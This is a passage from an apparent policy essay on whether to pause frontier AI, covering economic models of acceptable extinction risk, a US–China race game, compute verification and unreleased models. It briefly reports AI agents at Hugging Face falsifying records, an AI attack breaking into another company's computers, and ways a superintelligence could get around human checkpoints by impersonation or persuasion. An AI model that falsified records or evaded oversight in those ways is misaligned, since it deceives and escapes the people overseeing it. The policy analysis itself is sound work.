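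- **Quality of life.** AI might make life better for people who were never going to die that year, and a delay would cost them a year of the improvement. If it made every year 10% better, each person would lose the equivalent of a tenth of a year. Set against 40 remaining years, this adds about 0.25 points to the break-even point and favours speed.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has worked out how much existential risk a society should accept in return for growth. In the simpler of his two models, from Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, an AI raises consumption by a rate *g* each year and has a probability *δ* each year of killing everyone. A society that wants the best expected outcome should keep running it until

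*v(c)* = *g* / *δ*,

where *v(c)* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000, so *v* is now roughly 6. If growth is 10% and the yearly risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 10, and it is worth running the AI until people are rich enough for *v* to rise from 6 to 10. If the yearly risk is 2%, the right-hand side is only 5, and society should switch the AI off at once. Jones says that he made up both risk figures for illustration.

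How quickly *v* rises depends on how fast extra money loses its value to people who already have plenty, which economists describe with a number, *γ*. When *γ* is 1 (log utility), extra money loses value slowly, and consumption has to grow 55-fold before *v* reaches 10. That takes 40 years, by which time the total chance of extinction is about one in three. When *γ* is 2, consumption has to grow by only 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a total extinction risk of 4%. In slides from a talk, Jones (2025) explains the difference by saying that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television. People who are already comfortable would rather have more years to enjoy what they own.

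In his second model, a society either adopts AI, with a one-time risk of extinction at the moment of adoption, or never adopts it. AI raises growth from 2% to 10%, and in some versions it also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| How fast extra money loses value | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
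|---|---|---|
| Slowly (*γ* = 1.01) | 35% | 57% |
| Faster (*γ* = 2) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still (*γ* = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even if AI made everyone infinitely rich overnight, the acceptable existential risk without medical gains would be only 7.1% when *γ* is 2 and 2.6% when it is 3. So growth alone is a weak reason to accept a large one, unless extra money stays unusually valuable as people get richer. Longer lives are a far better reason, because extinction also affects how long people live, and in this model extra years of life do not lose value as quickly as extra money does.

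Giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings no medical gains, but raises it above 90% if it does, because later generations would live longer too. This result comes from comparing AI now with no AI ever. A year's delay would not deprive later generations of long lives, so the result is not a reason to oppose one.

Jones acknowledges that he left out the possibility of waiting while safety work lowers the risk. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, added pauses to the model and, after correcting a coding error in 2025, found that pausing was best for some parameter values. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones applies the same economics that justifies taking some risk with AI to spending on reducing that risk. He calculates that in most scenarios it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even for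 a society that cares nothing about future generations.

### Bostrom's best date for superintelligence

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without it. With it, they might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching it would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is about 40. If successful AI added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

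These startling figures again come from comparing now with never. When Bostrom allows people to wait while safety work reduces the danger, the best waiting time in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the chance of catastrophe today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch immediately. The tables in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show what follows when safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. With a starting risk of 5%, people should not wait at all. With 20% they should wait about eight months, with 50% more than nine years, and with 80% almost fourteen. Very slow safety progress often favours an early launch, because waiting achieves so little, and very fast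 progress makes a long wait unnecessary.

Bostrom's result depends heavily on his assumption that the death rate before AI is 2.5% a year, the constant rate that would leave people with 40 years on average. The actual rate is about 0.75%, because much of the world's population is young and will face most of its risk of dying later. Putting 0.75% into the same formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to about eleven years. The best wait for people now alive would be somewhat shorter, since their death rate rises as they age. Even so, Bostrom's constant rate greatly exaggerates how many people would die because of a short delay, and so overstates the case for hurrying.

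Other assumptions can make the best launch date earlier or later. In the same example, with a starting risk of 20%, caring less about the distant future lengthens the wait from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best choice is to launch immediately. If people are also moderately averse to gambling with their lives, the best choice is to wait about a year.

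Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, and he acknowledges that anyone choosing a date all things considered would need to look at other factors too. Including those factors could reverse his conclusion. The earlier *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) suggests that a risk of a few percent might be a rational gamble for humanity, but that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk. An ageing chief executive or president could therefore have good personal reasons to move faster than humanity should.

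In *full speed ahead*, Häggström rejects Bostrom's paper as an argument for "AI accelerationism", a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That description is fair for the early stages of development, which Bostrom would often like to speed up, but less fair for the end. Bostrom thinks safety researchers will learn fastest once they have the actual system to study, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to reach artificial general intelligence quickly, then stop for months or a few years before deploying it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan works only if developers recognise when they have reached artificial general intelligence, can contain it, and are willing to stop while rivals are close behind.

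### Safety learned through use

Some opponents of a pause think it would make AI less safe. Developers discover many faults only when large numbers of people use a system, and the public learns how far to trust it by using it. Schools, banks and police forces can adapt to slightly better models released every few months, but everyone would have to adapt at once if companies stopped for years and then released something far more capable. OpenAI has long defended gradual release on these grounds. Pachocki's observation that safety methods have usually advanced along with capabilities also supports this view.

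But people can keep learning from existing models while nobody trains a larger one. Slower progress would give them more time to find each model's faults before the next arrived. Learning from use also works best for mistakes that users can see and developers can correct. Releasing a model to millions of customers is not a sensible way to find out whether it will falsify its records, as some of the Hugging Face agents did.

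Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest just before wide release, when they can test the real system under controlled conditions. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, followed by about a year of somewhat slower progress. Nobody has measured these periods, and the hard problems may take much longer. He also considers repeated tests that are so crude that they can identify a terrible system but can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even then, it is better to use the results to decide whether to launch or wait than to fix a date in advance. This is an argument for a pause that ends when developers meet a safety standard rather than after exactly six months.

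### What piles up during a pause

A pause in training does not by itself stop factories from making chips, companies from buying them or researchers from finding better algorithms. If that work continues, it creates an overhang of unused computing power and ideas, which developers can use all at once when the pause ends. If the computing power available for one training run doubled every year, for example, a company that trained a new model every year could use twice as much each time. After a four-year pause, its first new run could use 16 times as much as its last, and researchers would have no experience of anything in between. In Bostrom's more extreme version, the pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on home computers, at which point no government could control them.

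This objection is serious for a long halt that covers only training runs, but much weaker for shorter or broader restraint. Governments could limit computing power, restrict the publication of training algorithms, as PauseAI suggests, and make developers resume in small steps, with tests after each. Demand for chips would probably fall too, since companies buy many of them to train larger models, though they would still want chips to run existing ones.

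An overhang can reduce the benefit of a pause without making the pause harmful. Lifland's estimate of the time gained by postponing a training run is small because of this effect, but it is still a gain. An overhang would make a pause harmful only if the jump in capabilities at the end were more dangerous than the same progress spread over the intervening years, by enough to cancel whatever safety researchers achieved in that time. That could happen if the researchers depend heavily on studying each new generation of models, but nobody has yet shown that it would.

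### Who would have the power to stop AI?

Enforcing a halt requires an authority that can inspect data centres, refuse permission and punish people who disobey, and opponents worry about how else it might use those powers. A government could stop private companies while exempting its own army and intelligence services, which would leave the most powerful AI with those least open to scrutiny. It could favour friendly companies. It could also keep extending a temporary ban, because some risk will always remain. Indefinite extension would be worse under a global ban, since development could not continue in another country. Bostrom fears that the system for enforcing a global ban might push the world towards totalitarianism.

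This worry applies to an actual proposal, the Sanders bill, which would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence with powers that would be very useful to a president who wanted to control the industry.

But continuing at full speed also concentrates power. A handful of companies already decide which models to train and how much the public learns about them, and a company whose AI improved itself far ahead of its rivals might become more powerful than many governments. In a democracy, restraint moves some of these decisions to officials whom courts can overrule and voters can remove. So the objection is mostly about how a pause is designed. Lawmakers can apply it to military projects as well, set an expiry date and require a new vote for any extension, and inspectors can check only the few very large data centres where companies train frontier models. Bostrom himself sees some promise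 in a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest centres are idle. As computing power gets cheaper, though, a lasting ban would have to cover smaller and smaller computers, and the surveillance that opponents fear would become harder to avoid.

### When rivals agree to slow down

In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) lists the second step in Amodei's plan as companies in democratic countries agreeing to limit the rate of unchecked progress. But American antitrust law exists largely to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI jointly promised not to improve their products for three months, their customers would get worse products than competition would have given them, much as car buyers would if carmakers agreed to postpone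 better engines.

A safety purpose may not protect the agreement from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The justices thought that Congress, rather than an industry, should decide when competition is too dangerous. Even the conditional promises that campaigners ask for could cause legal trouble. When a chief executive announces that the company will pause if every competitor does, a regulator could read this as an invitation to collude. Anthropic's offer to wait 60 to 90 days if others do the same has a similar form.

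Antitrust law is a real obstacle, but only to agreements between rivals to slow down. A company can legally wait on its own. Rivals can also lobby together for a law that binds them all, and if Congress imposed a waiting period, they would not need to agree on anything. Congress could instead exempt safety agreements, ideally with a regulator at the meetings to stop companies from fixing prices or shutting out newcomers. The White House accord does not obviously solve the problem. Its signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, but the terms that Hindustan Times describes include no exemption. Companies that say the law prevents them from coordinating have a fair objection, as long as they are also asking lawmakers to change it.

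### Doubts about the danger

All these arguments assume that AI might cause a catastrophe. Several well-known critics doubt this, for different reasons, and not all of them oppose restraint.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world over decades, much as electricity did. Factory owners took a long time to benefit from electric motors because they had to redesign their factories. Hospitals, courts and companies likewise have to change how they work before AI can do much there, and in dangerous fields they have good reason to go slowly. This gives people time to notice and correct problems. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic restrictions on who may build powerful models because they think these limits would concentrate power and make society more fragile. They would rather strengthen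 defences against misuse and accidents.

"AI as Normal Technology" is persuasive about hospitals but less so about AI companies, which adopt their own products very quickly, as Anthropic's programmers have done with Claude. The attack on Hugging Face did not depend on wide adoption, since it began in an internal test. But the attack hurt nobody and people corrected the problem, as one would expect with a normal technology.

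Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that language models reason unreliably and will not lead to general intelligence without other methods. He still signed the 2023 pause letter, because unreliable systems can do serious damage when people depend on them. The linguist Emily Bender, a stronger critic, thinks language models produce plausible text without understanding it, and she dismissed the same letter as hype. She wants rules that make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for the harm their products do now. Events in 2026 have weakened the view that these systems cannot do much. They do not settle whether the systems understand anything, but a program that breaks into another company's computers is dangerous whether or not it understands what it is doing.

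Other sceptics accept that superintelligence is possible but think people would stop it in time. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls this the checkpoints argument. It holds that an AI would depend on humans for electricity and chips, and that people could refuse to give it the fully automated economy or access to weapons it would need to take over. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn off the computers. He has since become more worried. Noticing can also be slow, as when OpenAI took a week to notice the attack on Hugging Face.

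Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, reply that a superintelligence could get around later checkpoints by earning money, impersonating people or persuading them to help. They have more confidence in the first checkpoint, the decision whether to build it. The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the threat of a malevolent, all-powerful computer, "don't build one", is roughly what the people who want to ban superintelligence are asking for.

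The philosopher Huw Price thinks many sceptics set the wrong standard of proof. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought the real figure was nearer 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price suggests this as a very crude upper limit on the risk from a technology that could kill everyone. To meet that standard, a sceptic has to be almost certain that catastrophe won't happen, rather than just think it unlikely, when other leading scientists in the field disagree.

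Taken too far, this principle would let anyone block anything by imagining a terrible enough outcome. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His argument is a good reason to investigate the danger and insist on evidence of safety, but it does not show that a pause would reduce the danger. The same principle also applies to disasters that restraint might cause, including the permanent police state that Bostrom fears.

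## If some developers slowed down, would others carry on in secret?

People who oppose a slowdown often say that China would carry on regardless. It might do so openly, because its leaders expected to gain, or it might promise to stop and then continue in secret. Game theory can show when a country has good reason to keep racing. Whether a country could cheat unnoticed depends on verification, the means of checking that each party is keeping an agreement to hold back.

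### The race as a game

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a contest in which two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause, which means halting for a time to make their work as safe as possible. Most of the team are philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

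Four quantities decide what each state should do:

- The capability gap is the distance between the leader and the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the winner takes everything, and a state that loses safely gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, compares a catastrophe with a safe win, which is worth 1. If *C* is 3, a catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good. Both states suffer it, whichever of them caused it.
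- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, reflects doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. When it is low, a small lead or a burst of speed almost settles the race.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of what it builds, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. They assume no such risk for a state that wins after pausing. There are then four possible outcomes. If *C* is high enough, both states pause. If it is low enough, both race. In between, each may prefer to pause as long as the other does, but race if it fears the other will. And when one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it.

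Take two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1). If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one of them races, its chance rises to 82%. Its expected payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), because a racer that wins does so safely 85% of the time and causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. When *C* is 1, this comes to 0.57. The same formula gives a state's payoff in the other cases:

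| What the two states do | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |

When *C* is 1, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 0.28, although both would get 0.50 if they paused. Companies face the same prisoner's dilemma. When *C* is 3, a state does better by pausing if its rival pauses, because it gets 0.50 rather than the 0.33 it would get by racing, but it still does better by racing if it expects its rival to race. When *C* is 10, it does better by pausing whatever its rival does. A mutual pause becomes stable once *C* passes about 1.6, and racing is never the better choice once *C* passes about 8.9.

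A smaller prize, *W*, also helps. With *C* still at 1, a mutual pause becomes stable if *W* falls below about 0.77. Writing in The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha, a public policy specialist who applied the model to Amodei's essay, points out that Trump's slogan "whoever wins AI, wins" implies the maximum *W*, which leaves the least room for an agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. It also warns that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the danger harder.

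Between the two thresholds, whether a state should pause depends on how confident it is that its rival will too. When *C* is 2, it should pause only if it is at least 79% sure. When *C* is 3 it needs to be 48% sure, and when *C* is 5 only 20%. Good verification could supply much of that confidence, and the more leaders fear a catastrophe, the less reliable inspections need to be.

### When the leader pauses and the laggard sprints

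The United States and China are not equally matched. Suppose the gap between them is 0.2 and *C* is 2. If both make the same choice, the leader has an 88% chance of winning. The leader should now pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard should race, because racing against a leader that has paused raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

Sinha thinks Amodei's plan assumes this situation, since Amodei expects China to keep going and wants to shut it out with chip export controls. Sinha objects that in the model the laggard stops when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. He also objects that Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips but only one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

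The formula supports him. A wider lead makes the laggard harder to persuade, because a state that expects to lose everything has little to lose by racing. The laggard will match a leader's pause only if *C* exceeds 1.6 when the two are level, 3.6 when the gap is 0.2, and almost 4.2 when the laggard is hopelessly behind. But a wider lead also makes it less dangerous if the laggard races. With a gap of 0.5, a laggard that races against a paused leader wins only 3% of the time. Export controls could therefore make an agreement less likely, while protecting the United States if there is none.

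These numbers illustrate a way of thinking and do not predict what either government will do. In this example, the two states choose only once, and neither can resume racing after catching the other cheating. The results also depend on the 15% risk. If racing carried a 5% risk, *C* would have to pass 2.9, rather than 1.6, before a mutual pause became stable.

In practice, leaders' decisions depend on what they believe *C* to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that the value leaders believe in is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes. Most of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office and called the danger a hoax.

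### How far ahead is the United States?

Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was leading China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the lead has been shorter, about seven months on average, according to *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology. The article adds about two months because Epoch goes by release dates, and American companies often wait longer to release their best models.

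America's top developers have about 16 times as much computing power as China's, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that this alone should put the American developers about 13 months ahead. It thinks Chinese companies make up half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Chinese companies also save money by copying techniques that American companies have already tested and by buying training data after its price has dropped.

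Anthropic likewise says Chinese developers have world-class researchers and are "not far behind" in model quality, but lack chips. An analysis it cites puts the total computing power of the chips made by Huawei, China's main supplier, at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, The Decoder reports. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, because the restrictions it wants the government to place on chip exports and distillation would hold back its competitors.

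Open-weight models make the American lead less useful. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have published the weights of many of their models, and no later agreement could recall them. If Chinese companies keep doing this, holding back an American model delays the spread of its capabilities by roughly the length of the lead. Customers can also switch, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that many users have moved from expensive frontier models to cheaper ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and a low-cost version of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

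### Would China keep going at the same speed?

Amodei accepts that rivalry limits his own plan. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, he wrote that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". By Epoch's estimate of that lead, the companies could slow down by about seven months in total.

Some of China's progress comes from following American companies, so its speed depends partly on theirs. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, argues that a US slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from. ChinaTalk examines what this would mean for two kinds of restraint.

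If the government limited American companies' computing power, they would lose some of their lead but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability needs several times more computing power. If having 16 times as much computing power gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months, so American companies could give up half their computing power and lose only about that much of their lead.

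If companies instead kept building at full speed but released each model six months later, they might not lose any of their lead, because Chinese companies would also have to wait six months longer for new models to copy. But delaying releases, the form of restraint that best protects the American lead, also does the least to gain time for safety research.

China's dependence on American models may already be changing. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, although it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the defences work, the American lead should grow towards 13 months, leaving more room for a slowdown. But Chinese companies would then rely more on their own research, which an American slowdown would not affect.

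In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, doubts that any lead over China would satisfy Washington. Qian reports asking people there how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer. Qian also examines Chinese advantages that people cite as reasons not to slow down. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips it lacks. Talented researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

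Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) that concern for safety would affect the race too little to decide it. He estimated that the United States has a tenfold advantage in computing power, which gives it a lead of one to two years. His argument is convincing for tests and audits, but much less so for a halt lasting several years. Together, the replies to Amodei make a good case that the United States could slow down by some months without China's agreement. A much longer halt would require China to take part, or at least a way to stop China from catching up.

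### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI at a three-day summit in Washington in late September 2026. They agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said AI must always remain under human control. Neither government promised to slow down, and Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

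In November the two leaders met again in China. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this.

Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having the same second thoughts as the American chief executives. The state newspaper *China Daily* dismissed Amodei's plan as a way to slow China's progress, and complained that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". But Chinese regulators have said that AI needs monitoring because it could escape human control, and *China Daily* supported the dialogue.

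The new channel could matter in a race like the one Roussel and colleagues describe, even though it restricts neither country. If American officials used it to explain what happened at Hugging Face, for example, Chinese leaders might conclude that losing control would be more likely or more damaging than they had assumed. But an account from a rival that wants China to slow down may not persuade them unless it comes with evidence they can check.

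### What nuclear treaties could check

Fortune (2026) reports that some experts want the United States and China to make a deal like those on nuclear arms, with limits that each side can verify. Those earlier deals show how much verification can affect what governments agree to ban.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. It left underground tests legal because they were harder to tell from earthquakes and the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but both countries went on testing new weapons underground for more than 25 years. A treaty that banned only enormous AI training runs could similarly leave developers free to continue with smaller experiments and internal deployment.

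SALT I, the American–Soviet agreement of 1972, froze the number of long-range missile launchers, which satellites could count. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that treaties from SALT I to New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side to monitor the other with its own satellites and other technology, and forbade interference. But SALT I did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and both countries added more. Inspectors could similarly count computer chips, but researchers with better algorithms could get more out of the same number.

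Amodei also cites SALT as a precedent for an international speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Sinha replies that satellites can count missiles, but nobody has a way to measure the rate of self-improvement. A treaty would have to limit things that inspectors can observe, such as the number of chips or the time between finishing a model and using it for research.

### How much computing could a country hide?

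New chips are the easiest part of AI development to control, because very few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three companies make the high-speed memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that inspectors could therefore follow every new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. They think nobody could currently build a secret factory for such chips.

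Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest secret cluster. Many of those chips may belong to small companies that nobody has listed.

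An intelligence agency could search for a hidden AI data center by looking for its cooling equipment and electricity supply.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | What an observer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | A very large power supply and cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers on an unusually small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel |
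| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to hide them. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The figure of 10,000 comes from a single study of satellite images, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, since they also have secret sources.

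Satellite images help check what companies say about their own sites, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains. But they are much less useful against a government that builds underground. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that some aircraft carriers have reactors that can generate up to a few hundred megawatts, so a government might be able to power 100,000 H100s without using the public grid. Each year, chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. At that rate, computing that needs 10 MW today would need about 1 MW in five years.

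A hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would be tiny by 2026 standards. The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has about 1.1 million, according to Epoch AI. Yet 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take only about a month to perform 10^25 operations, the limit PauseAI proposes for a whole training run. A secret project of this size could not keep up with companies racing openly, but it could overtake them if they had really stopped for several years. It could save time by starting from published weights.

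The danger of cheating grows as a halt becomes longer or stricter, and as algorithms improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that Scher helped to write, would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Satellites cannot find a cluster that small. The paper also acknowledges that inspections could expose sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead.

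Developers can also spread training over many small sites connected by the internet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes this as a growing problem for anyone searching for large clusters. Informants and records of who has owned each chip would still help, because neither depends on the size of the site.

### Can inspectors tell what a computer is doing?

Even when inspectors know where a data centre is, they have to work out what its chips are doing. Sinha writes that, from outside, a data centre training a successor model looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes. That is true in a satellite photograph, but a meter inside the site can reveal more.

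When thousands of chips train a model together, they repeatedly calculate and then exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls in a pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a power meter outside the chips can detect this pattern even when the operator claims to be only running finished models. The most successful method of hiding it needed 93% more computing power to reach the same result, and was still undetected after a day in only about one run in seven.

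This is encouraging for agreements that limit training, but it requires the operator to allow a meter. It also cannot measure recursive self-improvement, because AI agents that write code or plan experiments for the next model are doing inference, just as they do when they answer customers. Inspectors would need to see what the agents were working on. Scher suggests several ways to do this, including having an AI system read a company's research code and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors would not learn its trade secrets. Someone would then have to make sure that the company showed the AI system all the code and that nobody had tricked or sabotaged the system.

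Some rules would be easier to check. For example, an evaluator working inside a company could confirm that the company had kept to Amodei's proposed waiting period before using a new model for research. An agreement between the United States and China would require each country to let foreigners or a trusted international body into its most valuable laboratories. The United States has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, but they work for its own government, which also licenses the plants.

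Small experiments may be impossible to police with any technology. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the new techniques behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that succeed in small tests fail in large ones, and some of the most important bring their full benefit only at large scale. A secret laboratory could produce promising ideas with eight chips, but it would often need a larger site, which would be easier to find, to learn which of them worked in frontier models.

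### People who might talk

Secret projects also need staff. Scher estimates that probably tens of thousands of people have skills that matter for frontier AI, few enough for intelligence agencies to notice if many of the best ones changed jobs or stopped publishing. Governments could interview these people and offer rewards and asylum to anyone who reported a secret project. The American financial regulator already pays informants 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their evidence, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

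If an informant named a secret site, international inspectors could visit it. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member country, which may not refuse, but no country has ever demanded one. Governments may be reluctant to accuse one another even when a treaty allows it, and an AI agreement would have the same problem.

Scher guesses that if governments made frontier research a crime, the effort going into it would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative. The estimate might be reasonable for companies and academics, who would lose their funding and risk prison, but a government running its own secret programme could protect its researchers from both.

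AI may also make informants less useful. A secret project that now needs hundreds of engineers might one day need only a few, with AI agents doing the rest. It would be easier to choose those few for their loyalty. Inspectors could monitor the agents far more closely than they could lawfully monitor people, but only on computers they had already found.

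## What is known about AI systems that have not been released?

Another version of the secrecy objection is that American companies, or the US armed forces, already have far stronger AI than anyone outside has seen, so limits on new models would come too late. This is partly right. The leading companies do keep models that are better than the ones they sell, and they became quite open about it during 2026. But the public evidence points to a lead of months, not decades.

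### Results from unreleased models

The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, because experts can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 proposal about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Axios reported that in September, five days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

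On 2 December, Anthropic posted a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. The Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that an internal model had found the argument. Google DeepMind published two papers in number theory the same day. Radar Digital reported that a team of AI agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, had done the work with an internal version of Gemini 4.

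A proof shows what an unreleased model can do, but not how far ahead of the public models it is. Companies choose which successes to announce, and they seldom disclose how many attempts failed or whether a public model could have done the same with equal computing power. One helpful comparison comes from OpenAI, which had been giving its models open problems for over a year but got groundbreaking results only after it upgraded to a better model, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Answers to long-standing questions then appeared one after another in a single Slack thread.

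Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* compares its scores with those of models that the public could already use.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Best public score listed |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Pro) | 77.8 | 57.7 |
| Expert questions, no tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 56.8 | 44.4 |
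| US mathematical olympiad, 2026 | 97.6 | 95.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 94.5 | 94.3 |

The gap was 20 points in software engineering and almost nothing in science. The science gap was small partly because the best public models had already answered nearly every question correctly, which left little room for a higher score. The two harder tests give a fairer idea of Anthropic's lead.

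### From first internal use to release

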